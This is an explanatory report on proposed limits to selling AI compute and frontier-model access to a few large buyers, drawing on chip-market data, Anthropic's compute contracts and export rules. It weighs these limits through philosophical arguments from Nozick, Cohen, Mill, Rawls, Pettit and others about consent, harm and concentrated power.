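# Limits on selling AI compute and frontier model access to a few large buyers

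## What is being sold, and the kinds of limit proposed

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence need very large numbers of specialised chips, and a small number of buyers take much of the supply. Many people also get access to the best AI models through a few intermediaries. Although these deals are voluntary, some lawmakers, officials and researchers want to restrict them because they expect harm to third parties or fear that the deals will concentrate too much power. Their proposals include export licences, quantity limits, price rules and priority for certain customers.

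### Compute, models and access

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, whether owned or rented. Developers need it for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers requests. Most AI chips in use are graphics processing units (GPUs), according to *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. GPUs were first used for video games, and they suit AI because they perform many calculations at once. Some large companies also design chips for their own AI work, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium.

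These chips differ a good deal in speed, so analysts convert counts of them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 GPU. *AI Chip Owners*, a data project of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision arithmetic) by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two thirds as fast as an H100, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips on one Indiana campus as 470,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is based only on the speed in the specification sheet and leaves out memory, networking and software, which also affect what a data centre can do.

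A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) classifies access to a model by which part of it the developer shares, what the recipient may do with it, and which group receives it. A developer might let the public type questions into a chat window, let an auditor inspect the model's inner workings, and let nobody outside the company copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Businesses mostly buy API access, which lets their software send requests over the internet and receive answers while the developer keeps the model. The type of access matters for regulation because a developer can withdraw API access, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a chip installed abroad is hard to get back.

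### From chip designer to business customer

The economists Gambacorta and Shreeti divide the AI supply chain into hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) and applications. The disputed sales involve hardware, cloud infrastructure and foundation models.

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips and pay a foundry to manufacture them. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia has over 80% of the market for AI GPUs; the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the lithography machines needed to make the newest ones. Nvidia sells the finished hardware to data centre owners, often through companies that assemble servers. Its main customers are the largest data centre operators, known as hyperscalers. The term covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle. Epoch AI quotes Nvidia's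 finance chief as saying that the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers accounted for a little over half of the company's data centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

Most of these owners rent compute to others as a cloud service. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 added CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX. Epoch AI notes that the cloud companies own nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips that their parent companies own. A regulator who counted only owned chips would therefore find that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading AI developers, have almost none.

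At the end of the chain, the developer sells model access to a much broader market of businesses, usually by the token, a small unit of text, code or image. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026), a report on the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Many of those customers buy Claude through an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than directly from Anthropic. The cloud provider bills them, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

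Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, rent compute to it, resell its models and offer competing models. The OECD describes a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler invests billions in a developer and the developer agrees to train and run its models on that hyperscaler's cloud. It can be hard to tell who the buyer is in such a deal, and a rule written for simple sales may fit it badly.

### The forms a transfer takes

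"Transfer" here covers any sale, lease, allocation or resale of compute or model access. A concentrated buyer is one of a few buyers who together take a large share of the available supply.

Anthropic's prospectus shows that even a single company can obtain compute in many ways. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the main contracts. The simplest is an outright sale, and Anthropic's supply agreement with the chip designer AMD, which it expects to exceed $20 billion, is close to one. Under a multi-year lease, the buyer uses particular machines for a fixed period. Anthropic is leasing TPU equipment from the chip company Broadcom for five years, at about $161 billion in rent, and cannot end the lease unless there is a default. Reserved capacity is a claim on a cloud provider's future output. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion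 between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Buyers often reserve capacity long before the machines exist. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had secured several gigawatts of TPU capacity that it expected to come online from 2027.

Other contracts are looser. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, while many of its own customers may cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Unlike most sales by the token, long reservations shut other buyers out for years.

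In an exclusive contract, the seller promises not to supply anyone else, or the buyer promises not to buy elsewhere. Sole use of a facility has a similar effect on a smaller scale, since nobody else can use that facility while the arrangement lasts. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The nearest counterpart for models is selective early access, in which a developer lets chosen organisations use a model before others can, or instead of a general release. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing.

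Resale passes compute or access to someone who has no contract with the original seller. Epoch AI describes how Microsoft rents compute from smaller clouds and rents it out to its own customers. The terms for reselling models vary. Anthropic pays for the compute behind the Claude models that the clouds sell, counts the full price as its own revenue and gives the clouds a share. OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts since the two companies renegotiated their contract in April 2026. Resale also makes limits harder to enforce, because a limit on the first buyer has no effect if that buyer can pass the compute or access on to others.

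### Six kinds of limit

A cap limits the quantity or share that a buyer or group of buyers may acquire or hold. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rules, which the Trump administration threw out, limited how many chips a middle tier of countries could import without a specific licence (Tom's Hardware, *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*).

An approval requirement allows a transfer only after an authority has agreed to it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a US rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

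A right of first refusal lets a named group buy before the seller may sell to others. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, a chip export bill, would create such a right for American buyers when a company wants to sell advanced chips to a "country of concern", such as China. The company would first have to offer the chips to American buyers by public notice and allow at least 15 business days for requests.

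A fair-price condition regulates the price or terms of a transfer, for instance by requiring equal terms for comparable buyers. The same bill would deny a licence to an exporter that gave foreign customers better prices or terms than it gave American ones.

A ban on exclusivity bars a seller from promising to turn away other buyers. Under such a ban, a cloud company could still rent an entire data centre to one developer, but it could not agree to keep that developer's competitors out of its other data centres.

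An inalienability rule lets a person hold or use something but not sell it. Under such a rule, a university given free hours on a government computer could use them for its own experiments but not sell them to a company.

Real measures often combine several of these. In 2026 the US Commerce Department considered a scheme with requirements that depended on order size. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have qualified for a simplified process, larger orders would have needed advance approval, and buyers of 200,000 or more would also have had to invest in American data centres. Epoch AI counts a chip of that generation as about 2.5 H100s, so the top threshold is about half a million H100-equivalents.

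### Three reasons for a limit

People who favour restricting a sale may have quite different worries about the buyer, and a single law can mix them.

One worry is that the buyer, or someone the buyer passes the goods to, may use them to do harm. The November 2026 licence rule is based on this worry. Its stated purpose is to stop companies based in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips in third-party data centres, and Johnson connects it with growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons. The risk depends on who the buyer is and what the buyer intends. Even a small buyer can pose it, and giving everybody else the same goods does not reduce it.

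A buyer who would never misuse a chip may still gain market power, the ability to raise prices or shut out competitors. The OECD observes that demand for AI compute often exceeds supply, and asks competition authorities to examine whether partnerships between companies at different points in the supply chain shut out rivals. A large developer might reserve capacity it hardly needs so that a competitor can't have it. Economists call the amount a buyer would pay solely to keep an asset from competitors its foreclosure value. Concern about market power, unlike concern about misuse, lessens if competitors can obtain similar amounts of compute on similar terms.

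A buyer with exclusive access to a very capable model might also gain political power by using it to influence elections, outmatch regulators or coerce a government. Competition between companies might not prevent this, because two firms that compete hard on price may both be too powerful for the state to govern. Some philosophers would object even if the buyer did none of these things, because they think people are already dominated when they live under a power that could interfere with them at will.

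In practice, each of the three worries can arise without the others. A small criminal group with an API account raises only the problem of misuse. A law-abiding cloud company that rents out most of a country's compute has market power, while a ruling party with sole access to a powerful hacking model may have nothing to sell and no market to dominate. Legislation separates the worries less clearly. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) summarises a US rule of January 2026 on somewhat older chips. Exporters must certify that their customers have adequate security, which concerns misuse, and that enough chips remain for buyers in the United States, which protects other buyers' access. The demand for investment in American data centres is industrial policy and addresses none of the three worries.

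Each limit suits some of these reasons better than others:

| Limit | Against misuse | Against market power | Against political power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Only where the harm takes a lot of compute | Yes | Yes, if it covers rented compute |
| Approval requirement | Yes, if the authority can trace the final user | Yes, if the authority considers competitors | Yes, but the authority gains power itself |
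| Right of first refusal | Only if it diverts goods from a dangerous buyer | Partly; it helps the favoured group | Weak; power may gather within that group |
| Fair-price condition | No | Yes | Weak |
| Ban on exclusivity | No; it may widen access | Yes | Yes, if others can afford to buy |
| Inalienability rule | Yes, if the first holder is trustworthy | Yes, against growth by purchase | Yes, against growth by purchase |

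A right of first refusal can do little to prevent concentration. The U.S. Senate bill, for example, would forbid officials to choose among American companies that want the same chips, so the exporter could sell them all to the largest company. An approval requirement is the most flexible of the six limits, so it leaves the most discretion to the person in charge, and that discretion is itself a form of concentrated power. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule gives the U.S. Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers warrant more safeguards.

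### The question

A third party is anyone affected by a transfer who is neither its buyer nor its seller. Economists call an effect on third parties an externality when the price of the deal does not reflect it. If a buyer uses rented compute to attack a hospital's computers, the harm to patients is an externality of the rental. If a developer reserves so much capacity that a university must pay more for what is left, the university's added expense is a pecuniary externality, meaning one that comes only through prices. Almost every large purchase has some effect on what others pay, and few people think that is a reason to forbid it.

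Restrictions can also harm people outside the deal. Kembery and colleagues warn that overly tight rules on model access could delay safety research and useful applications, and could themselves centralise power. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that giving American buyers priority would damage the worldwide market for American chips. Deciding whether to limit a sale therefore takes more than showing that it harms outsiders or that buyer and seller both want it. It also requires deciding when the effects on third parties justify overriding the deal.

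## Philosophical argument: does consent between buyer and seller settle the matter?

Suppose a company owns a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and rents them out in small blocks. A university is next in the queue for 200 of them, which it wants for six months of medical research. Then the leading AI developer offers to lease the whole building for five years, and the owner accepts. The university, which had no contract, must now wait a year for chips elsewhere or pay twice the price.

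The owner and the developer both want this lease, and neither has lied to or threatened anyone. Does the university have a complaint that could justify a rule against such leases? The philosophers discussed below did not write about data centres, so the conclusions about the university's case are this report's applications of their principles.

### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

The best-known argument that consent is enough comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He defended a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. In his entitlement theory, people hold something justly if they acquired it justly when nobody owned it, or if someone who held it justly chose to pass it on to them. Nozick contrasted this theory, in which justice depends on how holdings came about, with "patterned"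 principles, which require people's shares to be equal or to match something such as need or merit.

His example features Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star of the time, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Begin with whatever distribution of wealth you consider just. It might be equal shares. Everyone then has a right to what they hold.
2. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket. A million people come to watch him over the season, all of them willingly, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else has.
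3. The fans had a right to their money, and that right included the freedom to give it to Chamberlain.
4. People who stayed at home have no complaint, because they still have their own shares, which have not changed.
5. The new distribution is therefore just, although it no longer fits the pattern.

A government that wanted to keep the pattern would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back. The Fraser Institute's *How Liberty Upsets Patterns* (2023), a sympathetic restatement of this argument, concludes that patterned theories are incoherent because their defenders give people money and then have to stop them from spending it as they like.

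In the university's case, the data centre's owner corresponds to the fans and the developer to Chamberlain. The university has the same staff, budget and computers the day after the lease as the day before. If the fourth step is right, the university has no grounds for complaint.

The argument only works for holdings that were just to begin with. Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) objects that Nozick forgets about correcting past injustice and assumes that today's owners acquired their property justly. If the data centre's owner had obtained its land or power supply through a corrupt favour, the developer's consent to the lease would not correct that injustice. But this objection gives no reason to limit a sale by an owner who acquired everything honestly.

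### Cohen's reply

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a more general reply in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1995, first published in 1977). Cohen was a socialist, and his immediate aim was to refute Nozick's main argument against socialism. He rejected the fourth step, arguing that "a person's effective share depends on what he can do with what he has" (quoted in the philosophy blog post *Inequality, Freedom, and Power*, 2005). What a person can do depends in turn on how much other people have and how evenly it is spread among them.

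For example, if ten people with $100 each bid at an auction, all of them have some chance of winning. If one of them then receives $10,000, the other nine still have their $100, but they will lose every lot the rich bidder wants. Cohen concluded that third parties, including people not yet born, may have an interest against a contract that makes somebody very rich. He argued that one reason to limit holdings is to stop anyone from using them to gain "an unacceptable amount of power over others". This reason applies however the owner acquired the holdings.

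Cohen also argued that a fan who pays 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play basketball has not agreed to live in a society where Chamberlain is very rich. Many fans might prefer to keep their society equal, but none wants to stay at home without some assurance that enough others will do the same. A tax they had voted for would let them watch the game and keep their society equal. Data centre owners could be in a similar position. Each might prefer a market with many developers, since a single dominant customer could later dictate prices, yet each accepts the best offer it receives.

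In Cohen's terms, the university's effective share of compute has halved, because the same budget now buys half as many chips. His argument implies that the university has an interest against the lease, but not that the state should forbid it. He supports limits to prevent anyone from gaining an unacceptable amount of power. Leasing 10,000 chips is unlikely to give anyone that much power, though controlling most of a country's compute might.

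Nozick anticipated this objection. In a footnote, he considered whether a transfer might change a third party's options, and replied by asking what would follow if the two parties had separately used their holdings in the same way. The data centre's owner could have kept all 10,000 chips for its own work, which would have left the university just as badly off without any transfer. This is a good argument against rules that single out sales. It is weaker against Cohen, who objected to very large holdings whatever their origin. It also doesn't account for transfers that bring together things that are harmless apart. A data centre owner with 10,000 chips and no AI model can do much less with them than the developer of the best model.

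Nozick also answered more generally that people's choices affect the options of others all the time. If four men propose to the same woman, her decision matters a great deal to each of them, but nobody thinks the men should get a vote on it. A principle that gave outsiders a veto over every deal that narrowed their options would make ordinary life impossible. Cohen, however, needs only the weaker claim that some amounts of power over others are too great, and he was willing to let voters decide where the limit lies. That leaves the limit vague and gives power to whoever sets it.

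Nozick can still argue that the owner has a right to lease its building to anyone, and that the effect on the university is irrelevant so long as nobody has exceeded their rights. But he and Cohen disagree about whether ownership includes a right to sell without limit to a buyer who already holds a great deal, so he can't use that right as a premise. He admitted in his preface that the book contains no precise theory of the moral basis of individual rights. The 2005 blog post adds that the fans' freedom to spend their money does not give Chamberlain a right to receive it. A cap could therefore limit what one developer may hold while leaving the data centre's owner free to lease to anyone else, although the owner would lose its highest bidder.

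So the fourth step is false if it means that the deal does not affect outsiders. It may be true if it means that the deal takes nothing they had a right to, but that claim needs an argument that the Chamberlain story does not supply. Nozick did not give up the underlying view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* quotes his last book, from 2001, in which he still held that society should use coercion only to enforce respect for negative rights (rights against interference). On this view, the university has no claim that society should enforce, because nobody has interfered with it.

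### What consent covers

The legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* means roughly that a willing person suffers no wrong. It comes from Roman law, and courts in English-speaking countries still accept it as a defence against some injury claims. A boxer can't sue over a fair punch, because he gave up his right not to be hit when he entered the ring. But he couldn't give up anyone else's right. If his opponent throws a stool into the crowd and hits a spectator, the boxer's consent to the fight is no defence against the spectator's claim.

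The maxim would defeat a complaint from either party to the lease. If rents double next year, for example, the owner can't claim that the developer wronged it by signing at today's price. The maxim doesn't defeat the university's complaint, because the university never agreed to the lease. But the university still has to show that the lease violated one of its rights or damaged an interest that the law should protect, since people often have a right to do things that others haven't consented to.

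John Stuart Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, set much the same limit on consent. He held that people may settle by agreement whatever concerns only them, and that as a rule they should keep such agreements. Mill noted that the law makes exceptions for agreements that violate the rights of third parties and for some that injure the parties themselves. His extreme case was a contract to sell oneself into slavery, which he thought no court should enforce, because the seller uses his freedom to give up all his future freedom. That is an inalienability rule, but it is justified by the seller's own liberty. A company that leases out a building keeps its liberty, so the argument for limiting the lease has to rest on the lease's effects on other people.

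### Losing out and being harmed

Mill is the main source of the harm principle, which holds that society may restrict a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others. He considered trade "a social act" that society may regulate, because anyone who offers goods to the public affects other people's interests.

Mill still favoured free trade, mainly for its results. He thought goods are cheapest and best when producers and sellers are free and the only check on them is buyers' equal freedom to buy elsewhere. He considered restraint always an evil in itself, but thought restrictions on trade are wrong only because they fail to produce the results people want from them. A seller of compute who appealed to *On Liberty* would therefore have to show that a cap does not work, and could not rely only on owning the compute.

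Mill was more protective of buyers, and considered rules that make a product hard to obtain a restriction on their liberty. His example was poison, which people may want for good reasons as well as for murder. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because honest buyers would find it expensive and sometimes impossible to get one. He preferred that sellers keep a register of the date, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He also warned that governments can more easily abuse their powers to prevent crime than their powers to punish it. Applied to compute, this reasoning would favour recording who rents large numbers of chips over requiring approval for every lease, at least where the worry is misuse.

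Society may regulate trade, but not every loss in trade is a reason to do so. Mill pointed out that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from the disappointment of the others. Society gives the losers no right to protection from this, because people in general are better off when everyone can compete without worrying about disappointing others. It steps in only when the winner has used force, fraud or treachery. On the face of it, the university resembles a candidate who failed the examination, because it wanted the chips and another buyer offered more.

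The American philosopher Joel Feinberg built this distinction into his definition of harm in *Harm to Others* (1984). Someone harms a person, in the sense that can justify a criminal prohibition, only by both setting back that person's interests and wronging them. A baker who loses customers to a better baker is set back but not wronged, while a trespasser who crosses a field without leaving a mark wrongs the landowner but hardly affects the landowner's interests. The definition also accommodates *volenti*, because someone who freely agreed to a risk has usually not been wronged if things go badly.

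The university is worse off, because its research will start a year late or cost twice as much. Whether it was wronged depends on details the story has so far left out. If the owner took a deposit or promised the university its turn, the owner broke its word, and contract law can deal with that. If the developer got the building by spreading a false rumour that the university could not pay, that was fraud, and Mill would allow society to step in. If the developer simply paid more and needed the chips, neither author gives the university a claim. The price increase alone is a pecuniary externality, and economists have their own account of when those matter.

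The case is harder if the developer does not need the building and leases it only to keep the chips from its competitors. It has used neither force nor fraud, so it seems to pass Mill's test. But Mill wanted sellers left alone because buyers could go elsewhere, and this lease is meant to prevent that. He ignored the losers of a competition because competition serves the general interest, and idle chips benefit only the developer. Neither reason applies here, so a follower of Mill could support a limit if there was good evidence that it would work.

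Under Feinberg's definition, whether the lease is harmful depends on whether outsiders have a right that others not buy up supplies merely to exclude them. People who accept the definition can still disagree about that right, and so about whether the lease is harmful or just hard bargaining. Supporters of a cap therefore have to argue for the right, not just point to the university's loss and call it harm. Opponents can't just call the loss "competition", since that assumes the right does not exist.

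### The owner of the only waterhole

Even Nozick thought there were some things nobody may buy. He adapted the idea from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people could make unowned things their own if they left "enough and as good" for others. Under Nozick's weaker version, which he called the Lockean proviso, taking an unowned thing does not create a permanent property right in it if this worsens the position of others who are no longer free to use it.

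Nozick's proviso limits purchases too. If nobody may take all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may take some of it and buy the rest, even from willing sellers. The owner of the only waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if there were many others until a drought he didn't cause dried them up. In Nozick's view, the right to charge any price was never part of the property, so the emergency does not override the owner's rights. Consent between buyer and seller therefore does not always settle the matter, even in the theory that gives it the most weight.

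However, Nozick expected the proviso to almost never matter. As someone buys more of a scarce good, the price of the rest rises, which makes it hard to acquire all of it. He could imagine a buyer avoiding this by making secret bids to all the owners at once, so that each would sell believing the others still had plenty. A developer that signed confidential leases with many data centres in the same week would come close to this. But Nozick believed that a free market would not in fact violate the proviso.

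He also excluded the loss people suffer when fewer things are left for them to acquire, and the loss a seller suffers when someone acquires materials, makes a competing product and takes the seller's customers. So a rival laboratory could not appeal to the proviso if it lost business because the developer had trained a better model on the leased chips.

Whether the university could appeal to Nozick's proviso against making people worse off depends on what its position is compared with. Nozick's baseline is roughly how people would fare if nobody could turn unowned things into private property. He thought this so low that people would fall below it only in a catastrophe or a desert-island situation, and a lower baseline makes the proviso less restrictive. The university is far better off than that, because without private companies it might have no AI chips to queue for, but it is worse off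 than it was the day before the lease. A Crooked Timber post points out a tension in Nozick's argument. He rejects judging justice by people's resulting welfare and does not claim that the changes he favours would make everyone better off than they are now, yet a few pages later he introduces a proviso about making people worse off.

If a purchase violated the proviso, Nozick would let the buyer remedy the violation by compensating the people it had made worse off. The developer might, for example, reserve 200 chips for the university at the old rent. A less strict theory than Nozick's could make that a condition of every lease above a certain size.

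### When more of the input can be made

Chips differ from the only waterhole in a desert because companies can make more of them. Nozick discussed a similar case, in which a medical researcher makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Patients may die without it, but he has taken nothing from them, because they can still get the same chemicals. Nozick added that someone who bought the researcher's entire supply would not violate the Lockean proviso either.

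AI chips and frontier models are more like this drug than like the waterhole, because they would not exist if someone had not made them. On Nozick's principles, then, a developer could probably buy every AI chip in the world without violating the proviso. If the proviso applied anywhere in the AI supply chain, it would apply to things that nobody made, such as building land or the river water that cools a data centre.

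Two of Nozick's other remarks complicate this. He thought patents should expire after about as long as others would have needed to make the invention themselves, and that independent inventors should be free to use their own work in the meantime. By the same reasoning, a chip designer's right to exclude others should weaken once those others could have designed a similar chip on their own. The second remark, in a note, favours large buyers. Nozick said the situation would be different if the last waterhole had survived because its owner took special precautions. A developer that reserved chips years ahead, while others thought the risk too great, could compare itself to that owner.

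Many people will find Nozick's baseline too low, since it would let one company buy every chip. But comparing everyone's position with the day before the sale is too strict, because every purchase of something scarce would then count against the buyer. Mill's standard falls between the two, as he asks whether others can still supply themselves elsewhere. For a manufactured good, the answer depends on how soon new supply will arrive and who has already reserved it.

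Suppose 100 units of compute exist and manufacturers add 50 a year. A buyer who takes 80 leaves 20 for everyone else. If the buyer leaves the new output alone, the others will have 70 units after a year, and high prices will encourage manufacturers to build more. If the buyer also reserves 40 of the new units, the others will have only 30. Buying existing chips causes a shortage that is likely to pass, but reserving future output prolongs it. The multi-year contracts for future capacity that AI developers now sign therefore deserve more attention than equally large purchases of existing chips.

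Reserving computing capacity does not always take it from someone else, though. A data centre's owner may be able to borrow the money to build it only because a developer has promised to rent all of it for years. Without that promise, the university would have had no chips to queue for, so the developer is in much the same position as the researcher who made his own drug. This is probably the best argument against limiting large leases in general. It does not cover the lease in the example, because the building already existed and the university was next in line. It is also weaker where manufacturers are already producing as much as they can, since a promise to one customer may then only divert chips from another.

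What people need the input for also matters. Nozick's examples of the proviso involve water and other things people need to stay alive. A year's delay to one research project is much less serious than going without those. Compute would be more like water if hospitals needed it to protect their equipment from hackers and could not get it at any price.

The university can still find chips within a year, so its case looks weak on this test as well. It would look much stronger if the same developer had taken similar leases on every other data centre and also reserved most of the next two years' output. But no single lease would have shut the university out, and nearly every owner could truthfully say that other data centres were still available when it signed.

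## Philosophical argument: harm through accumulated power

Suppose a country has 20 data centres, each with 5% of its AI compute, and one developer leases them one after another over three years. Hardly anyone notices a difference after the fourth lease, but by the sixteenth the developer controls 80% of the compute, and everyone else has to share the remaining four centres or rent from the developer. No single lease produced this outcome, so an objection to it has to concern the developer's total share.

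### Rawls on background justice

The philosopher John Rawls made an objection of this kind in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (Rawls, 1978). The basic structure is the way a society's main institutions fit together, including its constitution, forms of property and economy. Rawls accepted Nozick's starting point of a just distribution and people who make only fair agreements. But he argued that over a long period, the combined results of many such agreements are likely to leave great wealth in a few hands. That undermines fair equality of opportunity and what he called the fair value of political liberties, which means roughly that citizens can influence politics whatever their wealth. Later agreements are then no longer free and fair, even if nobody has cheated.

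Background justice is Rawls's name for the conditions that keep agreements fair. He thought that rules for single transactions, such as contract law, could not preserve these conditions, because the parties to one deal cannot foresee the combined effect of all deals. He therefore wanted two sets of rules. One corrects that combined effect, for example through taxes and inheritance law. The other governs individual deals, and people who follow both sets may otherwise do as they like. In a later restatement of his theory, he compared this with the draft in professional basketball, where the previous season's weakest teams choose first among the new players. The draft keeps the next season's games from being one-sided without cancelling anyone's past victories.

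Applied to compute, Rawls's reasoning supports a cap better than a ban on any particular sale. Under a cap of 40%, the developer could sign eight of the 20 leases with any owners it liked, and no official would have to judge which leases were worse than others. Everybody would know the limit in advance and could plan around it. Rawls made the same point in reply to Nozick's complaint about constant interference, arguing that rules people can foresee interfere with their plans no more than familiar taxes do.

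The ninth owner may still feel unfairly treated, because its lease would do no more damage than the eighth and would make almost no difference on its own. The British philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using the example of a thousand torturers who each increase a victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The data centres allow a simpler answer, because the cap applies to the buyer, who signs every lease and so makes a difference that no single owner does.

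This answer is less convincing if five unrelated developers take 16% each. Together they hold the same 80%, but each is well below the cap and can truthfully say that its own share is modest. Only a limit on their combined share would help, and somebody would then have to divide it among the five.

Rawls was concerned with people's prospects over a whole life and across generations, so a two-year chip shortage would hardly count unless it gave the buyer lasting political influence. *Why the Basic Structure?* (Hodgson 2020) explains that his principles of justice apply only to a society's major institutions, or basic structure. Scholars disagree about which institutions this includes. *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law* describes the conventional reading, on which the basic structure is roughly the basic liberties plus taxes and transfers, and excludes contract law. A Rawlsian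 who accepts this reading would rather tax a huge holding of compute than forbid it. But a developer that pays the tax still has the compute, and Rawls wanted background rules to prevent excessive concentrations of private power.

### Domination and the power to leave

Rawls argues that accumulated wealth is dangerous because of its effects on opportunity and politics. Republican philosophers, who are unrelated to the American party, object to the power itself. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. *Market Freedom as Antipower* (Taylor, 2013) explains that, in Pettit's account, one person dominates another if they can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time.

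Suppose the developer with 16 data centres sublets some chips to a university under a contract it can cancel on 30 days' notice. It never cancels, but the university's researchers begin to avoid publishing anything that might annoy it. On Pettit's definition, the developer already dominates the researchers, because it can cut them off without a reason and no competitor or regulator would punish it for doing so.

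Pettit describes three kinds of remedy: protecting the weak through law, regulating the powerful (he mentions measures against monopoly), and giving the weak resources of their own. For compute, these might be a ban on sudden cancellation, a cap on holdings, and public machines for universities.

Robert Taylor, a political theorist at the University of California, Davis, accepts Pettit's definition but expects more from competition. One of his examples is the Anaconda Copper Mining Company, which dominated the labour market of Butte, Montana. Workers with nowhere else to go must accept low wages and may have to put up with abuse. If there are many employers and it costs little to move, a bad employer loses its workers. Nobody has discretion over prices in a perfectly competitive market, so Taylor regards competition as a protection against arbitrary power, much like the rule of law. He would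 rather the state break up concentrations of market power and help pay for workers to leave, for example with relocation vouchers or a basic income, than supervise what happens inside firms. His later book, *Exit Left* (2017), calls for an activist government to do this.

Applied to compute, Taylor's approach would favour rules that make it easy to move software between clouds, and grants that small users could spend with any provider. It would allow a very large purchase as long as other buyers could still get chips at a competitive price. It would also protect sellers, such as a data centre owner whose building suits only one very large customer and who is therefore in much the same position as a miner in Butte.

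The power to leave helps people only if they have an alternative. Taylor discusses a case, borrowed from the political theorist Richard Dagger, in which one person owns all the apples and there is no other food. Compute is less essential than food, but while chip factories are at full capacity, a customer who leaves a supplier may wait two years for chips elsewhere. Taylor accepts that where competition is very hard to establish, the state may instead have to give the weaker side a say in decisions.

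Taylor's argument is also limited because it concerns freedom in economic exchange. A citizen whose government has sole access to a powerful surveillance model isn't its customer and can't take her business elsewhere, so exit helps much more with market power than with political power. Pettit would not be satisfied if two giant developers kept each other in check, because he thinks setting one private power against another may reduce domination but never ends it.

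### Exchanges that societies block

Some goods are not for sale at any price. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the American political theorist Michael Walzer called these blocked exchanges, and his list includes human beings, political offices, criminal justice and exemption from military service. He thought each good should be distributed according to what it means to the people who share it, so that success in one sphere, such as business, doesn't bring success in all the others. He also held that beyond a certain scale, the means of production are no longer ordinary commodities, because they give their owners power over people.

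The economist James Tobin had made a narrower case in 1970. He remarked that any good graduate student could prove that a market in votes would benefit both buyers and sellers, yet democracies forbid it. Tobin generally favoured giving poor people money and letting them choose what to buy, but he made exceptions for votes, military service, and necessities whose supply cannot grow quickly, such as goods rationed in wartime. Compute is closest to the last exception, which would justify rationing only while the shortage lasted.

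In *Noxious Markets*, the philosopher Debra Satz (2010) gives two reasons against letting people sell their votes. First, the poor would be much more likely to sell, so the rich would gain disproportionate power. Second, voting is supposed to follow a common discussion of what is good for everyone, and treating votes as private property would undermine that discussion even if the rich gained no extra power. In *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets* (Satz, 2023), she adds that the objection would remain even if all the parties were well informed and equally powerful, so it does not depend on a market failure.

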